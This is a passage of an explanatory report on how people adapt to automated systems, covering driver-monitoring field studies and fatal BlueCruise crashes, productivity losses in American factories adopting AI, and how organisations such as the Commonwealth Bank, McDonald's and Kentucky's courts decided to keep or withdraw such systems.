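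The third group was distracted about a third of the time from the start. It used Pilot Assist for 26 hours, far more than the others, so this is the most reliable figure in the table. These drivers may have adapted within their first few trips, too quickly to show up in a comparison of two-week periods. They also differed from the other groups. The researchers had recruited people who drove at least 100 motorway miles a week, and their training stressed the system's benefits, whereas earlier training had stressed its limits. Their cars also had a second update, with more urgent reminders to hold the wheel.

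*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites the journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that newer systems, which steer for longer without a break, lead to more distraction. That is plausible, but too many things changed at once in the study to show it. Reagan told the IIHS that the team could not say for sure whether the software was responsible.

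Research on whether drivers relax is mixed. Reagan and colleagues describe work by McDonnell and colleagues, who retested drivers after six weeks with partial automation and found that mental workload was higher with the system on than in manual driving. On simple motorways, though, workload with the system on had fallen since the first test.

### Learning what the reminder requires

Most of these systems remind drivers to pay attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how 14 people with no experience of partial automation responded to Autopilot's reminders during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Autopilot monitored drivers with a sensor that registers turning force on the steering wheel, and did not use the car's driver-facing camera for monitoring at the time.

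When the sensor registers too little force, a silent message and a flashing blue light appear on the central screen. If the driver does nothing, the car adds one tone, then two, then a continuous one. Finally, it slows down and disables automated steering for the rest of the trip, which is called a lockout. Nudging the steering wheel or turning one of its small scroll wheels stops the sequence. In sequences that continued past the silent stage, that stage lasted 13 seconds on average.

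The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 reminders, of which 98% ended at the silent stage.

| Week | Reminders that ended at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Serious warnings fell by 64%, but the video suggests that drivers were mostly learning the system's timing rather than learning to pay attention. Mueller and colleagues examined the period from ten seconds before each silent reminder to ten seconds after it. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of that time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent looking away from the road at something other than the screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers took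 about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both weeks, but once the reminder stopped, they took their hands off again about a second sooner in the fourth week.

Reminders also went increasingly to drivers with no hand on the wheel. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders but were not turning it enough for the sensor. By the fourth week, the figure was 43%. Applied to the rates in the table, these shares imply that reminders to drivers with no hand on the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles, while total reminders rose by only a quarter. This calculation is rough because analysts could not code the hands in every video.

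The reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because the message was on the central screen. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder and 56% during it.

In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), David Harkey, the institute's president, explains the result as ordinary learning. He says drivers will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they find that this counts as paying attention. The study supports this fairly well, but it filmed behaviour only around reminders, the drivers were new to the car as well as to Autopilot, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Mueller and colleagues do not know whether behaviour had settled by the fourth week.

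### Why a month without a crash is weak evidence

Neither field trial measured how well drivers supervised the system. Hand position and gaze are only indirect signs of this, and dangerous errors are too rare to count in a month of driving. A software company can recheck old changes for faults that its reviewers missed as they became less thorough, but if a driver looks at a phone for ten seconds and the road stays clear, there is no missed error to find later.

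Suppose a car makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles, and that every error the driver misses causes a crash. A driver who covers *m* miles and misses a share *q* of the errors has no crash with probability

e^(−*mq*/10,000).

In this example, a careful driver misses 5% of the system's errors and a careless one misses half. After 1,000 miles, about a month of regular use, 99.5% of careful drivers and 95% of careless ones will have had no crash. If a driver is initially equally likely to be either, a month without a crash lowers the probability that they are careless from 50% to 49%. A year without a crash, or 12,000 miles, lowers it to 37%. These figures assume that every missed error causes a crash. Many end harmlessly, so a crash-free record is even weaker evidence that a driver is careful.

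The driver sees the same clean record and may reasonably relax. Reagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which drivers using partial automation turned to other tasks and then did not recover from an unexpected failure, even though the researchers had told them to stay alert for one.

A carmaker may not know its own full crash record. According to the NTSB, Ford learned of one of the two fatal crashes described below two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the other after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

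### Two crashes with the monitor satisfied

In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling hands-free at about 75 mph in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered away.

The Ford's driver had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. But ordinary use would have taught him little about this danger. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, because false alarms would make it brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual omits this limit. A driver could follow moving traffic for months, with the car slowing correctly every time, without discovering it.

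BlueCruise monitors the driver's eyes with a camera, and it had warned this driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. During the last five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station, and glanced at the road three times for a total of one second. The system classed him as attentive and gave no further warning, because it warned only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. There is no evidence that he had learned to exploit this, but his glances had much the same effect as the Tesla drivers' nudges.

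A week later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing two people. This case is less informative about attention, because the driver was impaired by alcohol and the car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. She was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put a test driver in the same position in a similar car, the camera system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

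The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes. Ford told WardsAuto in response that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Both claims can be true because the NTSB mainly criticized the design.

### Whether stricter monitoring can hold attention

The best argument for reminders is that drivers respond to them. In the Tesla study, lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and the driver with the most lockouts responded faster over time. Mueller and colleagues conclude that losing the system for the rest of a trip deters even people inclined to misuse it. If drivers learn to do whatever the system requires, requiring more attention should make them more attentive.

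The Volvo study offers some support. The third group, whose cars had the more urgent reminders, took their hands off the wheel for about four seconds at a time, compared with an average of 11 seconds for the first group in its last two weeks. Volvo's representatives said they would expect shorter periods from the new design. Yet the third group was also the most distracted, so the reminders may have kept drivers' hands on the wheel without keeping their eyes on the road.

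Cameras can monitor the eyes directly, and the rules for them can be much stricter than Ford's were. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates the safety of new cars, requires the following for its top ratings:

| Rule | Ford in the two crashes | European programme |
|---|---|---|
| Warning after one long look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Warning for repeated short looks away | none | 10 seconds in total within 30 |
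| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | not detected | must be detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. The European limit is 10 seconds, though watching the road for two seconds in between would have reset the count. The NTSB asked Ford to add warnings for accumulated short glances to its new vehicles, and asked the US road safety regulator to require them of every carmaker. The European Union requires all new vehicles to have a system that warns distracted drivers from July 2026.

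Tests show some carmakers already do better than others. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a test driver looked away from the road while holding a foam block in both hands. The Lexus system gave a sound and a visual alert after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven other systems had not given two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. The test measured how fast a car reacts to a deliberately inattentive driver, not how real drivers behave after a month with the stricter system, when they have had time to learn its rules too.

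Faster warnings may also not be enough for a driver who looks up each time and then looks away again, as did the man in San Antonio, who set off two warnings in 21 seconds. Mueller and colleagues suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that a system could track how often it has already warned the driver on a trip and escalate sooner if the warnings keep coming.

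## Factories: productivity losses before gains

Productivity fell in American factories that adopted AI. Many economists would have expected it to follow a J-curve, dropping at first and later rising above its old level.

One of two explanations for the fall is that adjustment really does reduce output. A factory that reorganises a production line makes less while staff move machines, learn new routines and fix mismatches between steps. It may also run the old line as a backup until people trust the new one.

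The other explanation is that the statistics miss part of what the factory is producing. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a major new technology requires a lot of investment, such as in new routines, that national accounts measure poorly. Suppose 10 of a factory's 100 workers spend a year redesigning its routines while the other 90 carry on as before. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, although the factory has produced a better way of working. When the new routines pay off, productivity growth looks better than it is, because nobody recorded the investment behind it. Counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017.

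A fall in measured productivity may be only a gap in the statistics, in which case the factory has lost nothing. If the fall comes from adjusting to the new system, the output is lost, and waiting is worthwhile only if later gains make up for it. Neither explanation covers the possibility that the system is faulty, which could cause the same fall.

### What the Census Bureau asked

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the J-curve in individual factories and firms. They worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey, which plant managers usually answer. Their main analysis covers about 28,500 plants in 2021. A second covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms, for which they had data on AI use in 2017 and business results from 2012 to 2021.

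The survey defined AI as a machine-based system that learns about its environment and then makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards a goal set by people. Managers reported how much they relied on AI in six functions, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and which technologies they used, such as machine vision or AI-enabled robots. In 2021, 22.8% of plants used AI, and it covered about 8% of production. The systems were mostly prediction systems from before the spread of chatbots, so the results may not apply to language models.

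McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of AI use. They report effects per standard deviation of that index, roughly the gap between a plant with average AI use and one with distinctly more.

| Comparison | Difference in value added per standard deviation of AI use |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021, allowing only for other data-analysis tools | +10% |
| Also allowing for IT spending, size and industry | +0.6% (could be chance) |
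| Also allowing for management, age and machinery | −1.3% |
| Causal estimate for plants in 2021 | −44% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | −1.9% |

Plants with more AI had higher value added (the worth of their output minus what they paid for materials and other supplies), mainly because they were bigger and better equipped. Their value added was slightly lower than that of plants with similar size, management and machinery.

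Such a comparison would make AI look better than it is if successful plants adopted it first, but McElheran and colleagues found no sign of this. If anything, plants that had been less productive in 2019 used more AI in 2021, which would make AI look worse than it is. Comparing the same firms over time reduces this problem because it removes lasting differences between them.

### Why the causal estimate is so large

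To estimate the effect of AI itself, the researchers needed something that made some plants use more AI but had no other influence on their productivity. Economists call this an instrumental variable. They used a survey question about obstacles to adopting AI, in which 12% of managers named a lack of AI expertise at the plant. Plants whose managers did not name it used more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. If expertise affects productivity only through AI, the whole 6% must come from that small difference in AI use. In logarithms, the effect of a full standard deviation is

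−0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77,

which is a fall of about 54% in output per worker. Allowing for machinery as well reduces the loss to 44%. The standard error on that figure is large, and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%.

Dividing by 0.083 multiplies any error by about 12. If plants without the skills gap were 1% less productive for a reason other than AI use, the estimate would include a false loss of about 11% from AI. This could happen because managers who complain about missing AI expertise have probably looked into using AI, and such managers may run better plants anyway.

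McElheran and colleagues tested whether their instrument, reporting no skills gap, affected productivity other than through AI use. They looked at workshops making small custom batches and at firms with a single plant, two groups in which plants reporting no skills gap did not use more AI. If the instrument had such an effect, plants without a skills gap should have been less productive in these groups too. They were about 2% and 1% less productive, respectively, which could be chance. But both margins of error are wide enough to include the 6% gap in the full sample, so the test could easily have missed such an effect.

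There are also legitimate reasons for the causal estimate to be larger than the simple one. Survey answers about AI use are imprecise, which weakens a simple correlation but not an instrumental estimate. The instrumental estimate also excludes plants that expected such large gains that they would have adopted AI whatever their expertise. The 44% figure applies only to the roughly 3% of sampled plants whose decision depended on having the expertise. These plants were much less likely than average to be highly digitised, so their systems probably had less data to learn from. McElheran and colleagues do not consider the figure representative of digitally advanced adopters.

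The evidence that AI use reduced productivity at first is moderately good, since three different methods found a loss. The 44% figure is a poor guide to what a typical factory should expect. A loss of a few per cent is more plausible, although the 1.9% figure may be too low because some of the firms studied had already had up to five years to adjust.

### What changed inside the plants

Using the same instrument, the researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI added about $2.9 million to a plant's unfinished stock, increased its robots by about half and cut its workforce by about 43%. It also reduced annual profit by about $11 million, as much as the average plant earned. The sizes of these effects are as doubtful as the 44% figure. Together, though, the effects support the first explanation of the J-curve, because a gap in the statistics would not increase a plant's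 unfinished stock.

Many American factories follow lean production, which keeps very little unfinished stock between steps. An increase in that stock therefore suggests that the steps had fallen out of sync, or that managers wanted a reserve in case the new system failed. The robots suggest that plants were rebuilding their production lines around the AI. The researchers could not tell which workers left, or whether plants later hired different ones.

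Losses can also occur while the software is learning. McElheran and colleagues give the example of an AI system that controls the settings on a production line. It starts with settings that work fairly well and tries others to find better ones. Some of the trials waste output, so production falls even if the operators do everything right.

Some factories seem to have had smaller productivity losses. In plants that make a few products in a continuous flow, the estimated loss in output per worker was about a third rather than 54%, though this could be due to chance. Steady production gives a prediction system more repeated cases to learn from. In the firm data, the average loss was about 2.5%, but only about 1% in firms that put distinctly more emphasis on entering new markets.

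### Older plants and the practices that catch errors

In the causal estimates, nearly all of the loss occurred in plants at least 25 years old. In those plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use also lowered structured management scores by about 0.83 standard deviations. These scores measure practices such as setting production targets and tracking performance indicators. Front-line workers became less likely to review the indicators and less aware of the targets.

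McElheran and colleagues combined the 0.83 with results from a field experiment on management in Indian factories, and estimated that the lost practices alone would reduce productivity by 32%. They therefore attribute roughly half of the estimated 68% loss at older plants to the lost practices. An earlier draft of their paper, from April 2025, put the share at about a third, a figure that MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* repeats.

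Both drafts use the same estimates but different arithmetic. Suppose a plant starts at 100. If losing the practices lowers it to 68 and the other causes then lower it to 32, the practices account for 32 of the 68 points lost. If the other causes come first, they lower it from 100 to 47, and losing the practices accounts for only the last 15 points. The April draft divided the logarithms, which gives a third in either order. The practices' share of the loss could reasonably be anything from under a quarter to about half.

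The word "dropped" also overstates the evidence. The researchers inferred the change from the 2021 survey and the same instrument, without observing plants abandon their routines. In the simple comparison, plants that tracked production closely used slightly more AI than others.

If older plants did give up practices such as tracking indicators, they lost output and a way to notice errors. McElheran and colleagues describe a study by Levitt, List and Syverson of an American car plant where line workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve production. Lean production is also meant to expose problems. With little stock between steps, a faulty part soon causes trouble at the next one.

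If an AI camera that inspects metal parts started to miss a certain kind of crack, staff at a lean factory who review defect figures every week might trace the problem within days. In a factory that had stopped the reviews and built up three weeks of stock, the cracked parts would sit unnoticed for most of a month. Managers who expected a J-curve might blame the eventual complaints on adjustment, which would make the camera's mistake a masked error. The survey did not measure defects or how many of the AI's mistakes staff caught, so it is unknown how often this happened.

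### Recovery among the survivors

The evidence for the rising part of the curve comes from firms that used AI by 2017 and were still operating in 2021. Over those four years, firms with one standard deviation more AI use had 0.8 percentage points more growth in employment, 0.5 points more in revenue and 0.3 points more in output per worker. Employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5% over the same period.

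Between 2012 and 2017, the same amount of AI use was associated with 2.6% lower sales, so the 0.5-point gain by 2021 recovered less than a fifth of the loss. This comparison is rough because the two figures adjust for different things. The data show firms improving, but not that the average firm rose above its old level. McElheran and colleagues say they cannot identify the point at which the returns become positive.

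Older firms gained less. By the study's estimates, the advantage in revenue growth disappears for firms about 40 years old, and the advantage in productivity growth disappears at about 46. McElheran told a European Central Bank conference that older companies did not generally rebound, and that "surviving this seems like part of the problem" (Canepa, 2025, *Early AI adopters saw drop in output before bouncing back*).

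Leaving out the firms that closed can make a recovery look better than it was. Suppose 100 firms adopt AI. Over four years, 60 grow by 10% and 40 shrink by 20%, and 20 of the shrinking firms then close. The 80 survivors have grown by 2.5% on average. If the closed firms are included at their last recorded size, the average for all 100 is a loss of 2%. A researcher who saw only the survivors would report that adopters grew, and a manager might conclude that a struggling firm should wait for a recovery.

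The size of the survivorship bias depends on whether AI adopters closed more often than firms without AI, which the survivors' growth figures cannot show. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the later gains they found are probably still biased somewhat upward.

Firms that gave up on AI could also distort the results. The researchers sorted firms by whether they used AI in 2017, so a firm that tried it and removed it earlier does not count as an adopter, and its losses are missing from the adopters' results. A firm that removed it in 2018 still counts. If its sales then improved because the system was gone, the improvement would appear in the data as a gain from adopting AI early.

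It is unclear from national figures whether a wider recovery is under way. Fortune (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson saw the start of one in American jobs data, while the economist Torsten Slok found no sign of AI in the figures and wrote that there may or may not be a J-curve. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 80% reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The flat results could be the bottom of a J-curve, but they would look the same if no rise were coming.

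### What company figures leave out about operators

The Census data describe plants and firms but not individual workers, and a plant's productivity can fall while its operators get better at using the system. Suppose inspectors with AI check 120 parts an hour instead of 100, but the packing line can still handle only 100. The factory ships no more than before, and it has also paid for the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found something similar in 718 firms, where AI agents made programmers more productive but code review held back the firms' output.

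If a plant lays off its slowest workers when it introduces AI, its average output per worker can rise even though nobody has learned anything. A firm with several plants can also become more productive overall while the plant that adopted AI becomes less productive. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI were about 40% more productive if other plants in the same firm used it. This estimate is very large and comes from their instrumental-variables method.

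The study also cannot detect a learning period of weeks or months, because the researchers did not know the year each firm adopted AI and measured growth over four years. A plant where operators struggled for three months and then recovered would look much the same in these data as one where they never struggled.

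## How organisations decide to keep or withdraw a system

The factory figures show what happened to firms that used AI, but not how their managers decided whether to keep it. There is more evidence about such decisions from three organisations outside manufacturing. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced job cuts within two months of introducing a new system and reversed them less than a month later. McDonald's ended a test after more than two years. In Kentucky, judges gradually stopped acting on a risk score that state law still required them to consider.

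### The bank that cut 45 jobs and took them back

The Finance Sector Union said the Commonwealth Bank put a voice bot on its customer inquiry line in June 2025. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to the right specialist, and could also check a caller's identity and read out a balance. In July the bank told the union it would cut 90 jobs, and American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* attributes 45 of the cuts to the bot.

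The bank's evidence was that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to a newspaper report cited in MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable*. That is about 44 calls a week for each of the 45 jobs, or fewer than nine per working day. Identity checks and balance inquiries are usually short, so the bot had probably not taken over 45 people's work unless the bank was counting other savings too.

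Union members said that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union called the bank's claim a lie, but both sides could have been right about the numbers. Suppose customers made 50,000 calls a week in May and 54,000 in July, for reasons unrelated to the bot. If the bot handles 2,000 of the July calls, staff still have 52,000 to answer, 2,000 more than in May, so the bank needs more people than before even though the bot works as intended.

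According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank refused to share its call figures, so the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August, four days before the next hearing, news broke that the bank would keep the jobs. The decision followed what Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, calls a three-week "review". The bank told Information Age that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologised to the staff, who could stay, move to another job at the bank or leave with a redundancy payment. By the union's account, management admitted that it had not allowed for a rise in calls that lasted several months.

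The bank's managers made the first decision on at most two months of data, and the second under pressure from a union and a tribunal. They saw an early saving rather than an early dip, treated it as if it would last, and took a step that would have been hard to undo. The dispute was about the number of calls, so it does not show how often the bot misunderstood callers or what happened to those callers next.

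After the reversal, the bank kept the bot and continued to automate. In July 2026 Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* cited a Bloomberg report that hundreds of people who answered the bank's online chats for an outside contractor had lost their jobs. By May 2026 the bank's separate chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without human help. That figure may include customers who gave up, but it is based on far more experience than the bank had when it announced the first cuts.

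### McDonald's and the drive-through

From October 2021, McDonald's and IBM tested software that took spoken orders at the drive-through. About 100 restaurants took part, according to Nation's Restaurant News' *McDonald's is ending its AI drive-thru test with IBM*. In a June 2024 memo, Mason Smoot, McDonald's chief restaurant officer for the United States, told franchisees that the company would switch the software off by 26 July. According to the memo, quoted in The Washington Times (2024), the test was meant to find out whether automated ordering could make the crew's work simpler and the service faster.

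McDonald's never told the public how the software did on either point. It declined to comment on accuracy, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*, while IBM called the technology "fast and accurate in some of the most demanding conditions". Customers posted videos of absurd orders on TikTok, but these don't show how often the software made mistakes. If each of 100 restaurants took 500 orders a day for 900 days, the software would have handled 45 million orders. Even if it got 99% of them right, 450,000 would have been wrong, more than enough to account for the videos.

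McDonald's almost certainly did not end its IBM test during an early dip in performance, because two and a half years is too long for restaurant crews to have still been learning. It may have waited too long, but outsiders cannot judge that without knowing what result the company wanted and by when. Fortune (2024) reported that McDonald's still expected to use AI at its drive-throughs, and that Taco Bell was embracing its own voice system about a month after the IBM test ended. The two chains used different software, so Taco Bell's decision does not show that McDonald's was wrong to stop.

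The test was easy to stop because it was small. McDonald's has more than 13,000 restaurants in the United States, and fewer than one in a hundred had the software. Crews at the other restaurants kept taking orders themselves, so the company still had a comparison group and staff who could do the job without AI.

### Kentucky's judges

Courts in Kentucky use a statistical tool to estimate the risk that someone who has been arrested will fail to appear for trial or commit another crime before it. A 2011 law required judges to consider the tool's score when deciding on bail, the money a defendant must put up to leave jail before trial. The aim was for judges to release more low-risk people without asking for money.

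The law seemed to work at first. In the months after it took effect, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Megan Stevenson, the law professor who studied the change, told The Intercept (2020) that "judges were going back to their prior ways". Ashley Spalding, a local researcher, had also noticed judges overriding the score.

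A review six months after the law took effect would have reported a clear success. The immediate effect was large, but the habituation effect reversed much of it over four and a half years. The legislature had adopted the score and never repealed the requirement, but judges went back to their old practice one case at a time, without any organisation deciding that they should. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who compared Kentucky with Virginia, write that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

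The judges may have had reasons for the drift, which Stevenson attributes to habit and which could also be read as algorithm aversion. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* used data on more than a million criminal cases and found that the law changed how judges set bail much more than it changed how many people left jail, since some defendants would have paid the bail anyway. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also rose. A judge who released more people and then saw some of them fail to return had a reason to become stricter.

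However, judges are likely to hear about it when someone they release commits a crime, while nobody finds out when someone they keep in jail would have returned to court without trouble. Judges who learn only from the errors they can see will drift towards asking for bail even if the score is a good guide. Kentucky could have detected this drift early by comparing from year to year how often judges released people with the same score. The state could then have decided openly whether the judges or the score needed correcting.

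### Stopping too soon and stopping too late

An organisation can withdraw a good system during an early dip in performance, or keep a bad one because it has already spent so much on it. Nobody can show that withdrawing a good system was wrong, because the organisation never sees the recovery it would have had. An organisation that keeps a bad system continues to collect evidence, but as long as it expects a recovery, it can treat each bad month as part of the learning period.

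Money already spent should not affect the choice, because it cannot be recovered either way. Suppose a company has spent $2 million on a system, and finishing the rollout would cost another $1 million. If the finished system would bring in $0.8 million, the company should stop. If it would bring in $1.2 million, the company should carry on, because it would lose $1.8 million on the whole project but $2 million by stopping now. People who consider past spending can therefore err in either direction, by continuing so as not to waste the investment or by giving up in disgust at what it has cost.

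Some past decisions do matter because they change what is possible now. If a bank has let its call staff go, it would have to pay to hire and train people before it could return to the old way. It can then be rational to keep a mediocre bot that the bank would never have chosen while the staff were still there. This is the best reason to delay steps such as redundancies until the results are known.

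Incentives also influence which organisations stop using a system, and when. Breast clinics kept using computer-aided detection for years because insurers paid for it, while Illinois ended its child-protection alerts under a new director who had no stake in them.

### What surveys of abandoned projects count

Many companies give up on AI projects. The research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed more than 1,000 businesses in North America and Europe for a 2025 report. It found that 42% had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before putting them into use, up from 17% a year earlier. The average company had scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept, which are small trials to test whether an idea works.

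These figures are of little use to a manager deciding in week four whether to keep a system, because companies dropped most of these projects before operators had used them in regular work. They also count projects rather than money or people. A company that tries ten cheap ideas and keeps the best three has abandoned most of its initiatives, but it is probably managing AI better than one that buys a single bad system and keeps it for five years. The rise from 17% to 42% could reflect disappointment, or just the many trials that companies had started during the excitement of the previous two years.

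The survey also can't show how many of the abandoned projects would have recovered, and most companies may not know. In the survey of executives mentioned in the previous section, most reported that AI had no effect on productivity. An executive who sees no effect is likely to decide whether to keep a system based on impressions, which misled METR's developers about their own speed.

### How confident a manager must be to wait

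When output falls after an AI system arrives, a manager can still work out how likely a recovery must be to justify waiting. In a hypothetical company, output is 10% below its old level four weeks after the system arrived. If this is a temporary early dip, it ends at week 12, and output is then 8% above the old level until week 52. If it is not, the company finds out at week 12 and withdraws the system, and output immediately returns to its old level.

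Waiting from week 4 to week 12 costs eight weeks at 10%, or 0.8 weeks of normal output, whatever the cause of the fall. If it was a dip, the company then gains 40 weeks at 8%, or 3.2 weeks of output. With *p* as the probability of a dip, waiting beats withdrawing at week 4 if

3.2 × *p* > 0.8,

which means that *p* must be more than 25%. Under these assumptions, the manager should wait even if the fall is probably not a dip, since the possible gain is four times the cost.

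This conclusion changes once the company counts errors. Suppose that until week 12 operators also let through mistakes, and correcting them takes a further 10% of output each week. Waiting now loses 1.6 weeks of output, and *p* must be more than 50% for waiting to be worthwhile. A manager who put the chance of a dip at 40% and looked only at output would expect to gain about half a week by waiting, but would lose about a third of a week on average. If the errors continued after week 12, the system would not be worth keeping, because the 8% gain would be smaller than the 10% lost to correcting mistakes.

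If performance has not recovered by week 12, the manager has to repeat the calculation. Leaving the errors aside, suppose that at week 4 the manager thought a dip and a fault equally likely, and that 70% of dips end by week 12. In that case, waiting was the right choice, because the chance of a recovery by week 12 was 35%. The lack of a recovery now makes a fault more likely. Of 100 such companies, 35 would have recovered by week 12, 15 would still be in a dip and 50 would have a fault, so the chance that this company has a dip is now 15 in 65, or 23%.

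Waiting another eight weeks would lose another 0.8 weeks of output. Even if every slow dip ended by week 20, only 32 weeks would remain to benefit from the gain, adding 2.56 weeks of output, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that this is a slow dip is above 31%. The manager should withdraw the system. This calculation excludes the 0.8 weeks already lost, and a manager who waits again because of that loss is making the sunk-cost mistake.

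At week 4, the company could also leave the system with a randomly chosen quarter of its staff and return everyone else to the old way of working. If that quarter recovers by week 12, the others start again, with 12 weeks at 10% below the old level and 28 weeks at 8% above it. The table shows the average result in weeks of output, compared with withdrawing the system for good at week 4 and not counting the cost of errors.

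| Chance that the fall is a dip | Everyone keeps the system | A quarter of staff keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | +0.12 |
| 30% | +0.16 | +0.27 |
| 50% | +0.80 | +0.59 |

Keeping the system for a quarter of the staff is the best choice when the chance of a dip is between about 13% and 37%. It also gives the company a comparison group, which makes it more likely to recognise a recovery. Above 37%, the loss from delaying the system for the other three-quarters outweighs the benefit of caution.

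All these thresholds depend on guesses about how long a dip lasts and how large the later gain will be. Vendors benefit when these guesses are high. If the eventual gain is 4% rather than 8%, the first threshold rises from 25% to 50%. The arithmetic also assumes that the company can measure the harm from an error in units of output. A hospital or a child-protection office can't do that with a missed cancer or an injured child, so it needs a limit that applies however large the expected gain.

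### Rules to settle before launch

It is easiest to agree on an error limit for pausing a system before anyone has a result to defend. Suppose an insurer finds errors in 2% of its finished claims before it introduces an AI system. It agrees before the launch that someone outside the project team will check 200 randomly chosen claims each week, and that it will pause the system if a check finds nine or more errors. If the error rate stays at 2%, a check will find four errors on average and trigger a needless pause only about once in 50 weeks. If the rate doubles to 4%, each check has a 41% chance of triggering a pause, and there is an 88% chance that at least one of the first four will.

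Without a rule for when to pause the system, a manager who hears in week three that a check found nine errors can easily blame the new staff, the unusual month or the learning period. The rule still lets the manager argue for restarting the system, but only after finding the cause. It should name the person who can order the pause, preferably someone whose reputation does not depend on the project. It should also say when the learning period ends, because otherwise any bad result could be blamed on people still learning.

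A weekly sample will not reliably catch rare, serious errors. If one claim in 10,000 ends in a serious injustice, the insurer could check 200 claims a week for a year and would probably find only one. To catch errors like that, the insurer has to test the system on cases whose correct answers are already known, or run a silent trial as Google's team did in London.

An organisation can pause a system only if it still has another way to do the work. McDonald's crews could take orders themselves the next day. The Commonwealth Bank could keep its 45 staff because it changed its mind before they had left. Delaying the cuts by three months would have cost it about 11 person-years of salary, but would have shown whether the rise in calls was temporary. Information Age reports that the Swedish payments company Klarna rehired some of its customer-service staff after replacing them with chatbots, and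 that IBM rehired people after automating much of its personnel work.

The remaining staff must also be able to do the work without the system. If they have lost practice, output falls after withdrawal while they recover their skills. Suppose that in the earlier example, without the extra errors, withdrawing at week 12 leaves output 5% below the old level for another eight weeks, whereas withdrawing at week 4 would have caused no such loss. That adds 0.4 weeks of output to the loss from waiting wrongly, and the chance of a dip needed to justify waiting rises from 25% to 33%. Regular days without the system, which van de Sande and colleagues recommended for colonoscopy, reduce this loss and show the organisation how well its staff can work unaided before it has to rely on them.

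Practice before live use can shorten the dip. In the example, a 10% dip lasting 12 weeks loses each person 1.2 weeks of output. Two days of practice take 0.4 weeks, so the practice makes up for that time if it removes a third of the dip. If the practice uses old cases with known outcomes, including some that the system gets wrong, the organisation can also measure oversight quality without exposing customers or patients to the errors.

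Kentucky would also have needed a rule to check, on a fixed date each year, whether the system still changes what people do. An organisation that watches only for errors can keep paying for a system without noticing that people have stopped using it.

### The duty to suspend in European law

European law will soon remove part of this decision from organisations' control for some systems. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest operating rules to "high-risk" systems. These include software used to choose job applicants or assess claims for public benefits, and AI in products such as many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the provision with a short summary, lists the duties of "deployers", the organisations that use such systems.

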